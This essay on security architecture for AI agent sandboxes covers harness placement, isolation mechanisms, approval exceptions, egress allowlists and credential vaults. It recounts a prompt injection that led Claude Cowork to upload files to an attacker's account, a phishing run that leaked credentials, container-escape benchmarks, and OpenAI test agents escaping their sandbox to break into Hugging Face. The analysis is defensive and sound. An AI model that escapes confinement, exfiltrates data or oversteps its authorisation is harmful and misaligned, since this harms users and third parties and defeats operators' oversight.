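NVIDIA's OpenShell, a program for running agents in confinement, puts a similar idea into practice. As NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* describes it, an orchestrating program first has OpenShell create a runtime, a confined environment with a fixed policy. The harness then starts inside the runtime, along with its plug-ins, MCP servers and tools. Any further agents it creates get their own runtimes, with limits they can't exceed. NVIDIA argues that a harness is a poor place for security guarantees because it is designed for people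 to modify, and code that people can modify can't reliably enforce limits on its own modification. NVIDIA also objects to harnesses that call the sandbox as a tool, since the agent might not call it. That objection applies to a harness that can also run commands elsewhere, but not to Mendral's, which can run commands only in the sandbox.

A separate layer comes closer than most harnesses to Anderson's reference monitor, because it can stay small and unchanged while the harness develops. However, it has to make decisions with limited information. A policy that allows a connection to a service may also allow the agent to send private data there, and NVIDIA accepts that policies can be wrong. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes a more selective layer that would compute a new allowlist for each tool call from the agent's identity, the origin of its inputs and any untrusted content in its memory. This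 layer would need a reliable record of how data moves through the agent. The operator has to trust the harness again if the harness supplies that record, while tracking the data within the layer makes the layer larger and harder to verify.

The operator still has to decide where to run the harness. If the harness and generated code share a runtime, they share its policy, unless the layer enforcing that policy can tell their processes apart. Another commenter on Hacker News suggested running the harness in one virtual machine and its tools in another, with all authorisation outside the harness. This confines an untrusted harness and keeps generated code away from it. The commenter thought this setup was about as safe as anyone can be at present, but found running tools across the two machines painful.

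### How Claude Cowork's loop moved

In the first version of Claude Cowork, the agent loop ran inside a virtual machine on the user's computer, together with the code that Claude wrote. If the virtual machine failed to start, the loop couldn't run, so Cowork was unusable and Claude couldn't help with the failure. Anthropic then moved the loop to the host and kept code execution in the virtual machine. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, when the virtual machine is unavailable, shell commands now return an error but the file and web tools continue to work. Claude can therefore still respond and help the user find the fault.

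Anthropic judged that moving the loop to the host had a minimal effect on security, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses the agent's code can reach. That is a good reason as far as code is concerned, but the loop itself also reads and writes files in the folders the user has connected, and it fetches web pages. It now does both on the host, where the application's permission system, not the virtual machine, limits what it can reach. A bug in that permission system could expose files that the virtual machine would have hidden. Across its products, Anthropic has found that standard components such as hypervisors held up, while the software it built around them had flaws. The move may well weaken security only slightly, but that depends on how good the permission system is.

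In the first version of Cowork, there was also no program outside the virtual machine that could exempt a command from its limits. Anthropic contrasts this with Claude Code, whose outside process can exempt a command from the sandbox. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) tested nono, a sandbox with a similar property, on an ordinary operating system. The paper explains that once nono applies its limits, no process inside can lift them during the session, and every process the agent starts inherits them.

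A boundary without exceptions is less convenient, because someone has to start a new session with wider limits if the agent needs an excluded file. The advantage is that the person who configures the boundary decides whether to allow access, rather than a user eager to finish a task. Anthropic recommends such a boundary for people who can't be expected to judge a shell command, such as many office workers. The loop can still run outside the boundary. Mendral's does, and it can't run shell commands without the sandbox either. Wherever the loop runs, the operator should look for any component that can run the model's commands outside the boundary.

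Cowork changed again in July 2026, when cloud sessions became the default, according to Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026). According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the loop and the code in these sessions again share one sandbox, which Anthropic runs on its own servers and destroys when the session ends. The sandbox holds only session tokens that expire within hours, never the tokens for connected services, and a proxy outside it controls its network traffic. This design is close to Browser Use's. Anthropic now runs the loop outside the sandbox in Managed Agents and inside it in Cowork's cloud sessions. A cloud session can still reach connected folders on the user's computer through the desktop app, so the app belongs in the operator's inventory. Some older desktop tasks continue to run the loop on the host.

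### Files in two places

Moving the loop out of the sandbox also separates the agent's notes and skills from the source code. On a laptop, they sit alongside the code, and the model reads everything with the same tool. Luzzardi's *The Agent Harness Belongs Outside the Sandbox* says this didn't work for Mendral because its sandboxes are disposable, so notes kept in one would be lost with it, and because dozens of engineers in the same organisation need to share them. Mendral therefore moved notes and skills to a database.

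The model still has one tool each for reading, writing and editing files. The harness checks the path in each call. It sends calls for workspace files to the sandbox, and calls whose paths begin with a name reserved for skills or memory to the database. Mendral could have added separate memory tools, but Luzzardi believes models work best with the plain file tools they were probably trained on, and sometimes confuse tools that do nearly the same thing. The essay offers no measurements to support this.

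The file tools follow the routing because the harness handles each of their calls, but shell commands bypass the routing. If the model uses the shell to search the skills folder, the command runs in the sandbox, where that folder doesn't exist. Mendral instructs the model not to do this and also parses shell commands to catch attempts. Luzzardi doesn't consider either measure airtight, but thinks they are good enough for now.

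For Mendral this is mostly a nuisance, because the search fails and the shell still can't reach the database. It would be a security hole if an operator relied on the same kind of routing to protect a file inside the sandbox, because a shell command could still print the file. Operators therefore have to keep confidential data where the shell can't reach it.

In Crewroom and the desktop version of Cowork, the file tools run in the harness, and the sandbox restricts only commands. An operator has to set each rule about files twice, in the harness's permissions and in the sandbox's settings, and a mistake in either can expose a file. Mendral avoids this for source code by having its file tools act inside the sandbox, where they face the same limits as the shell.

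The shared database also extends an agent's effective reach to other sessions. Sessions in the same organisation can read a note as soon as the agent writes it, so an attacker who injects instructions into one engineer's session may be able to influence a colleague's. If two sessions update the same note, the later version replaces the earlier one, which Luzzardi expects to cause trouble eventually.

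### Conditions that favour each design

Running the loop outside the sandbox is the better choice for an operator that writes its own harness and can keep the number of functions small, especially if some tools need privileges that generated code must not have, or if several users share the agent's memory. It also suits long tasks with a lot of waiting. Mendral suspends its sandboxes whenever no command is running and can resume one in 25 milliseconds. It could not suspend them if the loop had to keep running inside. But the operator has to make the loop survive server restarts, since a session can last for hours. Mendral does this by saving the agent's progress after every turn.

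Running the loop inside the sandbox is the better choice for an operator that installs someone else's harness and can't change how it runs its tools. It also suits agents that run many small commands or depend closely on the software installed around them. With this setup, the operator should assume that generated code can do whatever the harness can do, including altering any permission checks or logs that the harness keeps in the sandbox. The operator should therefore keep real credentials and the authoritative log outside the sandbox, as Browser Use does.

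Some operators must use a harness they don't trust and give it privileges that generated code must not share. Their best option is to run the harness and the generated code in separate sandboxes, with a service outside both to authorise requests. This takes more work to build and run, but is worth doing when the harness can reach something whose loss would do serious harm, such as a production database.

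## Setting the sandbox boundary and its exceptions

Wherever the harness runs, the operator needs to confine the code that the model writes. Sandboxing mechanisms differ in how much of the host they share with that code. The operator also has to decide who may allow a command to run outside the sandbox. This decision can matter more than the choice of mechanism, because even the strongest sandbox doesn't restrict commands that run outside it.

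### What enforces the limits

To open a file or a network connection, a program has to ask the operating system's kernel, and each such request is a system call. Process sandboxes rely on the host's own kernel to refuse some of these requests:

- Seatbelt is part of macOS. The kernel checks what a process does against a profile of rules.
- Bubblewrap is a Linux program that starts another program with a private view of the system, in which only chosen folders exist and there may be no network.
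- Landlock is a Linux kernel feature that a process uses to give up access to files, for itself and for every process it starts.
- Seccomp, also in the Linux kernel, limits which system calls a process can make.

A process can tighten its own Landlock or seccomp rules but can't loosen them. Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. On Linux, the operator can add a seccomp filter that stops commands from connecting to other local programs through Unix sockets.

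NVIDIA explains why the operating system, rather than the harness, should enforce these limits. The harness can inspect a command before running it, but can't monitor or control other programs that the command starts. Attackers exploit this by calling a forbidden program through a permitted one. The kernel's limits apply to both programs, however they start.

A container gives a program its own files and its own view of processes and the network, but the program still uses the host's kernel. gVisor adds a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program and handles the container's system calls, so code in the container has much less direct contact with the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own complete kernel and runs on virtual hardware that a hypervisor provides. Code that takes over that kernel still has to get through the hypervisor, or something the host shares with the virtual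 machine, to reach the host.

| Mechanism | What enforces the limit | Host's kernel shared? | Who can widen the limit | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The host's kernel | Yes | The program that starts each command, by giving the next one wider limits or none | Starts quickly, but some tools fail inside it |
| Container | The host's kernel, as the container software configures it | Yes | Whoever controls the container software | Container start-up; someone has to maintain an image |
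| Container with gVisor | gVisor's kernel, backed by the host's | Mostly not | Whoever controls the container software | As above, and some programs run slowly or not at all |
| Virtual machine | The hypervisor and the machine's own kernel | No | Whoever controls the hypervisor and the shared folders | A full boot, the most set-up work, and less visibility from the host |

Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* rates the effort of setting up Claude Code's built-in sandbox as minimal on macOS and low on Linux, a container as medium or higher, and a virtual machine as high. NVIDIA recommends a virtual machine despite the effort, because agents run arbitrary code and a flaw in a shared kernel can expose the whole host. It prefers gVisor to a fully shared kernel, but says gVisor's guarantees may be weaker than a virtual machine's. NVIDIA also argues that the delay virtualisation adds is often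 modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for the model. That is plausible for a long task in one virtual machine, but less so if the harness starts a new machine for every command.

A container's security also depends on how it is configured. Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues introduced the SandboxEscapeBench test in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (March 2026) and found that 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 reliably escaped containers with common configuration mistakes. A later revision reports that the newer Claude Mythos Preview saturates the public test set.

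### Who can make exceptions

Process sandboxes start with little overhead, but they break some tools, which gives people a reason to ask for exceptions. According to Anthropic, Docker doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox, and most database clients can't connect from it because they ignore the proxy that carries its network traffic.

Claude Code allows two kinds of exception to the sandbox. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, and the permission mode determines whether the user, a classifier or nobody reviews the retry. The user or administrator can also list commands that always run outside. In both cases the command runs with the user's full access.

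A standing rule that approves a command also approves its retry outside the sandbox. In June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written such a rule for some shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of the rules covered an interpreter such as Python, which can run any program. Someone who wrote such a rule to avoid prompts may not realise that it can also let a script run outside the sandbox. Auto mode sets aside these broad rules so that the commands go through its classifier.

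A command that always runs outside the sandbox carries a similar risk if it acts on a file in the workspace, because Claude can edit that file inside the sandbox and then run the command outside it. Anthropic therefore suggests first trying to keep the command in the sandbox and give it access to the one extra folder or network address it needs, which leaves the other limits in place.

Claude Code's built-in sandbox is off by default. Even when a user turns it on, Claude Code runs commands without it if the sandbox can't start, for instance because a Linux machine lacks bubblewrap. An administrator can make Claude Code exit instead, and can stop it from retrying commands outside the sandbox. But an administrator can't stop developers from adding to the lists of writable folders and commands excluded from the sandbox, because Claude Code merges these lists from several settings files.

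### Matching the boundary to the user

Anthropic chose a different boundary for each of three products, based largely on whether the typical user could judge what the agent was about to do.

In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The user never has to judge whether a command is safe. Most of the security work before launch went into protecting Anthropic's own systems and isolating customers from one another. This boundary limits what Claude can do, because the code can't reach the user's files and its workspace lasts only for the session.

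Claude Code needs those files. Its typical user is a developer who can read shell commands, so at launch it allowed reading and asked before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Within weeks users were paying less attention to the prompts, and Anthropic added the process sandbox. Experienced users automatically approve actions about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic doubts that this supervision will keep working as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once.

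For the office workers who use Claude Cowork, Anthropic originally chose a virtual machine that allowed no exceptions. Two of its six isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would hold even if the agent gained full control inside it. Users still decide which folders to share and which services to connect, which are security decisions most people can understand.

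This approach conflicts with NVIDIA's advice to use virtual machines for coding agents regardless of the user's skill. Skill is a reasonable guide to who can approve exceptions, but a poor guide to how much damage an escape would do. A developer's laptop often holds cloud credentials and source code that an office worker's doesn't, which is a reason to give the more skilled user the stronger boundary.

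### What the approval figures measure

Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission prompts in Anthropic's figures from spring 2026 and 97% in its figures from August. These rates are weak evidence of inattention, because most prompts concern harmless commands that a careful reviewer would approve too. Anthropic's comparison with plan approvals is better evidence. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval, against 3% of individual permission requests. Even this is indirect, because users may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

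Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Companies whose tools fail more often in the sandbox may see a smaller reduction. The figure doesn't show how many dangerous actions the sandbox stopped, whether users read the remaining prompts more carefully, or what damage sandboxed commands did within the workspace.

The figures for the automatic approver come from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The classifier missed 17% of overeager actions, meaning harmful steps the agent took to help the user but without the user's authorisation. That is nine misses out of only 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the actions from sessions where an employee refused them or someone flagged them later, so the sample leaves out any harm that nobody noticed.

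In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had approved. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

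The classifier also blocked about 0.4% of harmless actions, or two in every 500, in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees. A company with different systems could see a different rate, because by default the classifier treats only the code repository in use as trusted and needs additional settings to recognise the company's other services. Neither error rate covers edits to files in the project, which Claude Code allows without running the classifier. Anthropic allows them because developers can review the edits through version control, but that works only if someone reviews a file before another program acts on it.

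Anthropic's August article compares people with the classifier. A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with the text of a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. None of their own work was at risk, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. The test also used clearly dangerous commands, whereas the classifier's known weakness is in cases that depend on what the user meant.

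Test cases of that second kind seem to give much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an independent test in which auto mode missed 81% of risky actions. The test used 128 prompts that varied in how specific and how risky the request was. A model labelled the actions with some human checking, so the exact figure is uncertain. About a third of the actions never reached the classifier.

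Anthropic concludes that auto mode is at least as safe as the way typical users handle prompts, and it made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and it describes the classifier as a check on individual actions, not an isolation boundary. For containment, an operator should therefore assume that the classifier will sometimes grant any exception it can to a command that should have stayed in the sandbox.

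### When programs outside trust the workspace

A sandbox can fail to protect the host even if nobody grants an exception. In the build-repair example, the editor plug-in ran programs named in project settings that the agent could change. Build tools and version-control programs on the host can also run programs named in workspace files.

Developers keep such settings in their projects so that a colleague can build and test the code with little preparation. This was fairly safe when people wrote the settings and reviewed one another's changes. But an agent can now write these settings in seconds, possibly on an attacker's instructions.

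In July 2026, Cohen and colleagues reported seven boundary failures in four coding agents, two of them in Google's Antigravity editor. Google considered those two hard to exploit because a developer would first have to trust a repository that contained hostile text. It did not patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. But developers often open unfamiliar repositories, so operators shouldn't rely on this condition for protection.

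Cohen and colleagues recommend starting with a sandbox that denies everything by default, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. They also warn against approving a command by its name alone, because its arguments may make a normally read-only command write data or start another program. The operator should block the agent from powerful services on the host, such as the one that manages containers, unless the task requires them.

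Configuration files need protection even inside the workspace. Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to its own settings, to the folders where two common editors keep theirs, and to the settings and hooks of the Git version-control system. No rule that grants write access can override this, although a user can switch off all file isolation. A Git merge fails if it has to replace a protected file, and Claude may then offer to repeat the command outside the sandbox, where the protection doesn't apply, if the user agrees. Blocking the agent's writes also doesn't protect against hostile settings that arrived with the repository, which are a greater risk if the harness reads them before the user has agreed to trust the folder.

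Such protection also depends on a list of files, which can be incomplete. Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime can confine all of Claude Code, not just its shell commands. On macOS it checks each write as it happens, but on Linux it builds the list only at launch and misses repositories that the agent creates or copies later. Anthropic tells users that after an unattended run they should review anything the session created there.

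The most general fix is to run helper programs under the same policy as the agent. If the editor, its plug-ins and the build tools all run inside the boundary, a hostile setting gives the agent no access it didn't already have. NVIDIA recommends confining the whole development environment for this reason. Running all of Claude Code in the sandbox runtime, a container or a virtual machine is a partial fix, since it confines hooks and local MCP servers but not an editor the developer runs on the host.

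A confined harness still needs to save its own data, so users of the sandbox runtime have to make Claude Code's configuration folder writable. A session could use that access to leave a hook that runs without a sandbox at the next launch. Anthropic recommends blocking writes to the files from which Claude Code loads its configuration and leaving the rest of the folder writable.

### NVIDIA's rules for files

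NVIDIA's AI Red Team divides its controls into mandatory and recommended ones. One of the three mandatory controls limits network traffic. The other two require the operating system to block writes outside the workspace and to stop the agent from changing configuration files, wherever they are. Only the user may change configuration files, by hand, and the agent can't get permission to do so through an approval prompt.

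The recommended file controls are less strict. The operator should block reads outside the workspace except those the sandbox needs, and ideally allow those only while it starts. The operator should also delete and rebuild sandboxes regularly, for example after each task or every week, so that old source code and credentials don't accumulate.

NVIDIA combines these rules into four tiers:

1. The organisation lists sensitive files that no user can open to the agent, even by approving a prompt.
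2. The agent may read and write freely in its workspace, except for configuration files.
3. The operator allows specific exceptions that a task needs, such as reading one key file.
4. The sandbox refuses everything else unless the user approves that particular action.

NVIDIA insists that each approval cover only one action. Otherwise, a user who approves a legitimate change to a file that runs at start-up also approves any later change an attacker makes to it. But this rule means more prompts, and the tester study suggests that people check prompts less carefully as they see more of them. NVIDIA expects the first three tiers to settle most cases, which would keep prompts rare. If prompts are frequent, the fourth tier offers little protection, and the operator should move more files into the first tier.

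Blocking reads is only a recommendation. By default, Claude Code's sandboxed commands can read almost the whole computer, including credential files, though the user can block those files specifically or turn on a broader block. An attacker gains less from a secret that the agent can read but can't send anywhere, so the default relies heavily on the network limits.

A later NVIDIA article, *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, restricts writing further. It advises operators to let agents write only where nothing executes, and never to share a writable folder if something later runs programs from that path. A coding agent can't follow the first rule literally, because it has to run the code it writes to test it. The operator can instead let that code run inside the sandbox and make sure nothing outside runs it unreviewed. One way is to give the agent its own copy of the project and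 have a person review the changes before they reach the copy on the host.

### Limits on shared folders

An operator who shares a host folder with a sandbox can restrict what the agent does there. Cowork offers three settings: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. Read-only suits reference material, since the agent can't alter it. But the agent can still copy the contents into another file or a request to an outside service, so the setting doesn't prevent disclosure.

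The no-delete setting guards against an agent deleting files it judged unnecessary, which is a common and damaging accident. It doesn't by itself stop the agent from overwriting a file with wrong or empty contents, so the operator still needs backups or version history, stored where the agent can't write.

A symbolic link is a small file that points to another location. The program that enforces these settings should follow any such link to the real location before checking whether the agent may use it. If it approves the path first, a link inside the shared folder can lead to a file outside it. In company deployments, administrators can also limit which folders employees may share with Cowork, so the boundary doesn't depend entirely on each employee's choice.

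### What the host can no longer see

Stronger isolation also hides the agent from the people who monitor the host. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which watches the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. Cowork's virtual machine looks like a single process to that software, which can't inspect the files and commands inside. Companies that evaluated Cowork asked Anthropic about this, and some have to show regulators or auditors that they monitor every computer.

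Anthropic currently lets administrators export event logs from Cowork to investigate incidents, but it accepts that logs retrieved afterwards are no substitute for live monitoring. A process sandbox interferes less with monitoring because each confined command still appears on the host as an ordinary process.

An operator could install monitoring software inside the virtual machine, but code that gained full control of the machine could interfere with that software. Records kept outside, such as network proxy logs on the host, are harder for the agent to alter but show less of what happened. The operator also needs to monitor the host programs that use the agent's files. Cohen and colleagues advise recording which files the agent wrote and which programs outside the sandbox later read them, since a log of the agent's own commands would show only a permitted write to the workspace.

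## Limiting network access and credentials

Restricting file access isn't enough if the agent can send whatever it reads to anyone. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* also warns of the reverse problem, in which an agent with restricted network access but too much freedom to write files gains wider network access by altering system resources. The operator therefore has to limit both file access and egress, the network traffic that leaves the sandbox. The operator also has to decide which passwords, keys and tokens the agent can use, because these determine what the agent can do over a permitted connection.

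### Denying traffic by default

With default-deny egress, code in the sandbox can connect only to destinations that the operator has listed. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes how to do this with a container:

1. The operator starts the container with no network at all. Direct connections fail, and so do lookups of internet names.
2. The operator gives the container one opening, a local socket that leads to a proxy outside it.
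3. A program in the container sends its request to the proxy through that socket.
4. The proxy compares the requested domain with the allowlist and either refuses the request or forwards it. The proxy can also add credentials and keep a record.

Removing the network matters because some programs ignore proxy settings and try to connect directly. In a container without a network, those connections fail. A virtual machine can use the same design with a virtual socket, and a cloud deployment can use a firewall that blocks everything except traffic to the proxy.

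Vendors start from different defaults. OpenAI's hosted containers have no outgoing network access until an administrator sets up an allowlist for the organisation and a developer also asks for access in the request. Pluto Security, a security company, and hi120ki's *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?* both report that Anthropic's Managed Agents start with full internet access. Pluto tested the limited mode and found that its controls held up, but that the allowlist in effect included six addresses the customer hadn't entered. These belong to infrastructure that Anthropic's service uses, and an operator who documents only its own settings would miss them.

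When a command needs a new domain, Claude Code normally asks the user, who can allow the domain permanently. An administrator can have Claude Code refuse these requests instead of asking. Users approve nearly all the prompts they see, so refusing is safer wherever the administrator can predict which domains the work will need.

Even a strict list of permitted domains can be bypassed if the proxy checks only names. Claude Code's built-in proxy relies on the domain name that the program supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic, so code may be able to give a permitted name and reach a different site. Anthropic recommends closing this gap with a proxy that decrypts each request, inspects it and encrypts it again. The operator has to install the proxy's certificate in the sandbox so that programs trust it. Because this proxy handles all the traffic in plain text, including passwords, it needs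 strong protection itself.

### What an allowlist entry permits

People usually add a domain to an allowlist for one function, but the entry also lets the agent use the site's other functions. For example, a developer might add a code-hosting site so that the agent can download a library, and the agent may then also be able to publish files and post comments there. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can create a way to send out stolen data. Publishing there may require an account, but an attacker can supply one.

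Claude Cowork had this problem with Anthropic's own service. Its virtual machine allowed traffic to Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use Claude, because Cowork can't work without it. The API also stores uploaded files. In a case that an outside party reported to Anthropic, a file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the folder. The proxy let the upload through because its destination was permitted, and the files arrived in the attacker's account.

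PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the same kind of attack two days after Anthropic released Cowork. No step needed the user's approval. According to PromptArmor, the researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the flaw in claude.ai's chat service, and Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, but the more resistant Claude Opus 4.5 also leaked files this way in another test. A better model might have made such leaks less frequent, but they would still have been possible.

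Checking destinations more carefully would not have let the proxy stop the upload, because a legitimate upload and the attacker's came from the same virtual machine and went to the same address. They differed in the key, which determined whose account received the file, and the allowlist had no rule about keys. Anthropic's servers couldn't distinguish the two either, because the attacker's key was valid and a request from Cowork looks like a request from any other customer's program.

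Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts traffic to the API. It passes only requests that carry the token Anthropic issued to that virtual machine for that session, and it rejects any other key. It also blocks request headers that could make the server fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because a request's origin is clear only there.

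An agent that took full control of the virtual machine might be able to bypass a proxy inside it. The outer proxy would again see only a permitted destination. If all the sandbox's traffic goes through the host, the operator could run the same token check there, beyond the agent's reach.

Anthropic learned to treat each allowlist entry as a grant of capability. For each entry, the operator should list what the service can do, including under someone else's account, and then remove what the task doesn't require. NVIDIA describes a proxy that can apply an entry to only one program, so that a package installer can reach the package index but not GitHub. If the proxy decrypts the traffic, it can also restrict the program to certain request types and paths on the site. These rules help more against unexpected programs than against an agent that can start the permitted program itself and choose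 its arguments.

### A request the user appeared to want

In Anthropic's phishing exercise of February 2026, Claude sent an employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs of the same pasted prompt. If those runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for this prompt's success rate is roughly 80% to nearly 100%. Anthropic doesn't name the model, and an exercise with one employee at one company can't show how many people would paste such a prompt. Anthropic also didn't report a comparison, such as the same instructions hidden in a file, so the exercise can't show how much delivery through the user raised the success rate.

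There is still good reason to think this mattered, because the model's defences rely on what the user seems to want, and here the user seemed to want every step. Developers also handle credential files in real set-up work, so the request wasn't strange in itself. Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. A model that refused all such requests would also refuse much legitimate work.

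An operator needs both defences that Anthropic recommends, hiding the credential file and blocking the outgoing connection, because each covers cases that the other misses. If the attacker had chosen a service on the allowlist, as the attacker in the Cowork case did, a destination check would have let the credentials through. Hiding files doesn't help when the attacker wants data that the agent needs for its task.

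After the exercise, someone shared the working prompt in Anthropic's internal Slack for discussion, and a colleague pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. Anthropic added a distinctive piece of text to the thread so it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. Security teams should keep working attack prompts out of places their own agents read.

### The package service at OpenAI

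In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems, so it had switched off the safeguards that its products use. OpenAI (2026) called the test environment highly isolated. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through a service on OpenAI's internal network.

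That service was a copy of Artifactory, a program made by JFrog, but OpenAI ran it in its research environment and was responsible for what it could connect to. The service had access to the public internet, which the agents lacked, and they exploited flaws in the service to get online. There they found credentials that other people had exposed, and between 11 and 13 July they used some of them to compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

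Because of the package service, the effective-reach calculation would have included the whole internet. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) makes the general point that an agent gains the reach of any allowlisted service it can take over. The package proxy in the build-repair example has this structure, as do many ordinary build systems. A model being tested for hacking skill with its safeguards off is much more likely to attack such a service than most agents are, but an attacker who controls an ordinary agent might try.

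Agents gained administrator control of the Artifactory service in late June, according to OpenAI's technical report. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, after heavy use by the agents had made the service unavailable, responders found the compromise and took the service offline. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the vulnerable functions, restricted the requests that agents could make, and stopped giving new workloads a shared password for it. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents began using a different, previously unknown flaw to reach the internet through the rebuilt service.

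Fixing the known flaws had left the service's network access in place, so one more flaw was enough. After the break-in, on 20 July, OpenAI began denying all outgoing traffic from these research workloads and blocked their access to Artifactory, which it later removed from that environment. It also required each workload to run in a small virtual machine. In the longer term, OpenAI is adding two independent layers of network limits, one at the sandbox and one around the wider cluster of machines, with controls to stop a compromised workload or service from changing either. High-risk workloads are no longer allowed to reach the internet, even indirectly, except through a service that supplies cached web content for specific tasks.

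Most operators need a package service, but they can limit it. GitLab recommends letting the service connect only to the package collections it serves, and blocking build programs from its administrative functions, which they never need. GitLab also suggests watching for traffic that doesn't look like package downloads, such as long connections or large amounts of outgoing data. It advises operators to protect any internal service that untrusted code can reach as carefully as one exposed to the internet.

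A web cache needs similar limits. In May, agents created a repository on Hugging Face through a cache meant for controlled access to web content. OpenAI has not linked this work to the July break-in, but these agents also used credentials that other people had exposed. Keeping the operator's own secrets away from an agent doesn't stop it from using secrets it finds elsewhere. The proxy can block those by rejecting any credential that the operator didn't issue for the session, as Cowork's now does.

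### Three ways to keep secrets from the agent

An agent often has to use a service that requires a password or token. OpenAI warns that if the operator puts this secret in an environment variable (a named value that programs in the sandbox can look up), code written by the agent can read it. Operators have three main alternatives, which they often combine.

**Binding access to a resource at set-up.** When Anthropic's Managed Agents service starts a sandbox, it uses a repository's access token to copy in the code and set up a connection back to that repository. Anthropic says the agent can then fetch and send changes without handling the token. This resembles Hardy's capability, because the connection identifies one repository and carries permission to use it. An operator who copies the design should check where the token ends up, because Git can keep tokens in plain text. Anthropic lists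 Git's credential file among those to leave out of a sandbox. The method works only for resources the operator can name before the task begins.

A credential proxy runs outside the sandbox and adds secrets to permitted requests. In Managed Agents, Claude calls MCP tools through a proxy that receives a token for the session. The proxy fetches the matching credential from a vault and calls the outside service, so even the harness never receives the credential.

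Command-line programs are harder, because many expect to find a key in an environment variable. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* explains how its service satisfies them:

1. The operator stores the key in the vault and lists the domains that may receive it.
2. The sandbox gets a meaningless placeholder in the variable where the program looks for its key.
3. The program puts the placeholder in its request as if it were the key.
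4. As the request leaves, the service checks the destination and replaces the placeholder with the real key if the domain is on the list.

Docker uses the same pattern in its sandboxes. Operators who run their own sandboxes for Managed Agents can get the same effect with their own proxy.

Placeholder keys don't work with every program. Some programs check the key's format when they start and may reject the placeholder. Others use the key to compute a signature, which will be wrong if computed from the placeholder. Anthropic's service also replaces placeholders only in outgoing requests, so if a program exchanges its key for a temporary token, the real token enters the sandbox. Anthropic advises operators to make such exchanges themselves and store the resulting token in the vault.

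The operator must also choose which part of the request may contain the real key. Most services expect it in a header, a labelled field ahead of the main content, or body. The body often includes text that the agent is working on, so if the proxy replaces placeholders there too, the real key could end up in a document or message that other people can read. Anthropic recommends allowing the key only in the header, but its service allows both by default.

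**Short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens** are real credentials held in the sandbox that permit only certain actions and soon expire. In Cowork's desktop design, the user's credentials stay in the computer's password store, and the virtual machine gets a token with reduced permissions for one session. An administrator can revoke that token without logging the user out. Expiry limits how long a thief can use a token, but an agent can do a lot of damage in a few minutes.

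Narrowing a credential's scope limits an agent only if the service enforcing that scope is secure. The OpenAI incident supports Anthropic's decision not to rely on narrow scope alone. The agents used a flaw in the package service to turn their shared password into administrator access. Later, agents in another test recovered a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create their own administrator tokens. Expiry dates don't help much against an attacker with such a key, because the attacker can replace expired tokens with new ones.

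| Method | What the sandbox holds | What hostile code there can do | What the method depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding at set-up | A working connection to one resource | Anything the connection permits on that resource | The token staying out of readable files |
| Vault behind a proxy | A placeholder or session token | Anything the proxy permits, while the session lasts | The proxy's rules and the program's tolerance of placeholders |
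| Short-lived, narrow token | A real token | Use or copy the token until it expires or someone revokes it | The service enforcing the token's scope |

A vault is usually the best choice for a valuable key, because an attacker who controls the sandbox still can't steal the key and use it later. Narrow tokens are worth combining with a vault, because a mistake in the proxy's rules does less damage when the key has few permissions.

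### What the proxy will still do

Hiding a credential from an agent doesn't limit what the agent can do with it. Suppose a company gives an agent a key to its issue tracker that can create, read, edit and delete tickets in three projects, which makes 12 combinations of action and project. If the company moves the key into a vault and uses a proxy that lets any request to the tracker through, the agent can no longer copy the key, but it can still do all 12. Replacing the key with one that works for only one project reduces the number to four. If the proxy also blocks editing and deleting, the agent can only create and read tickets in that project.

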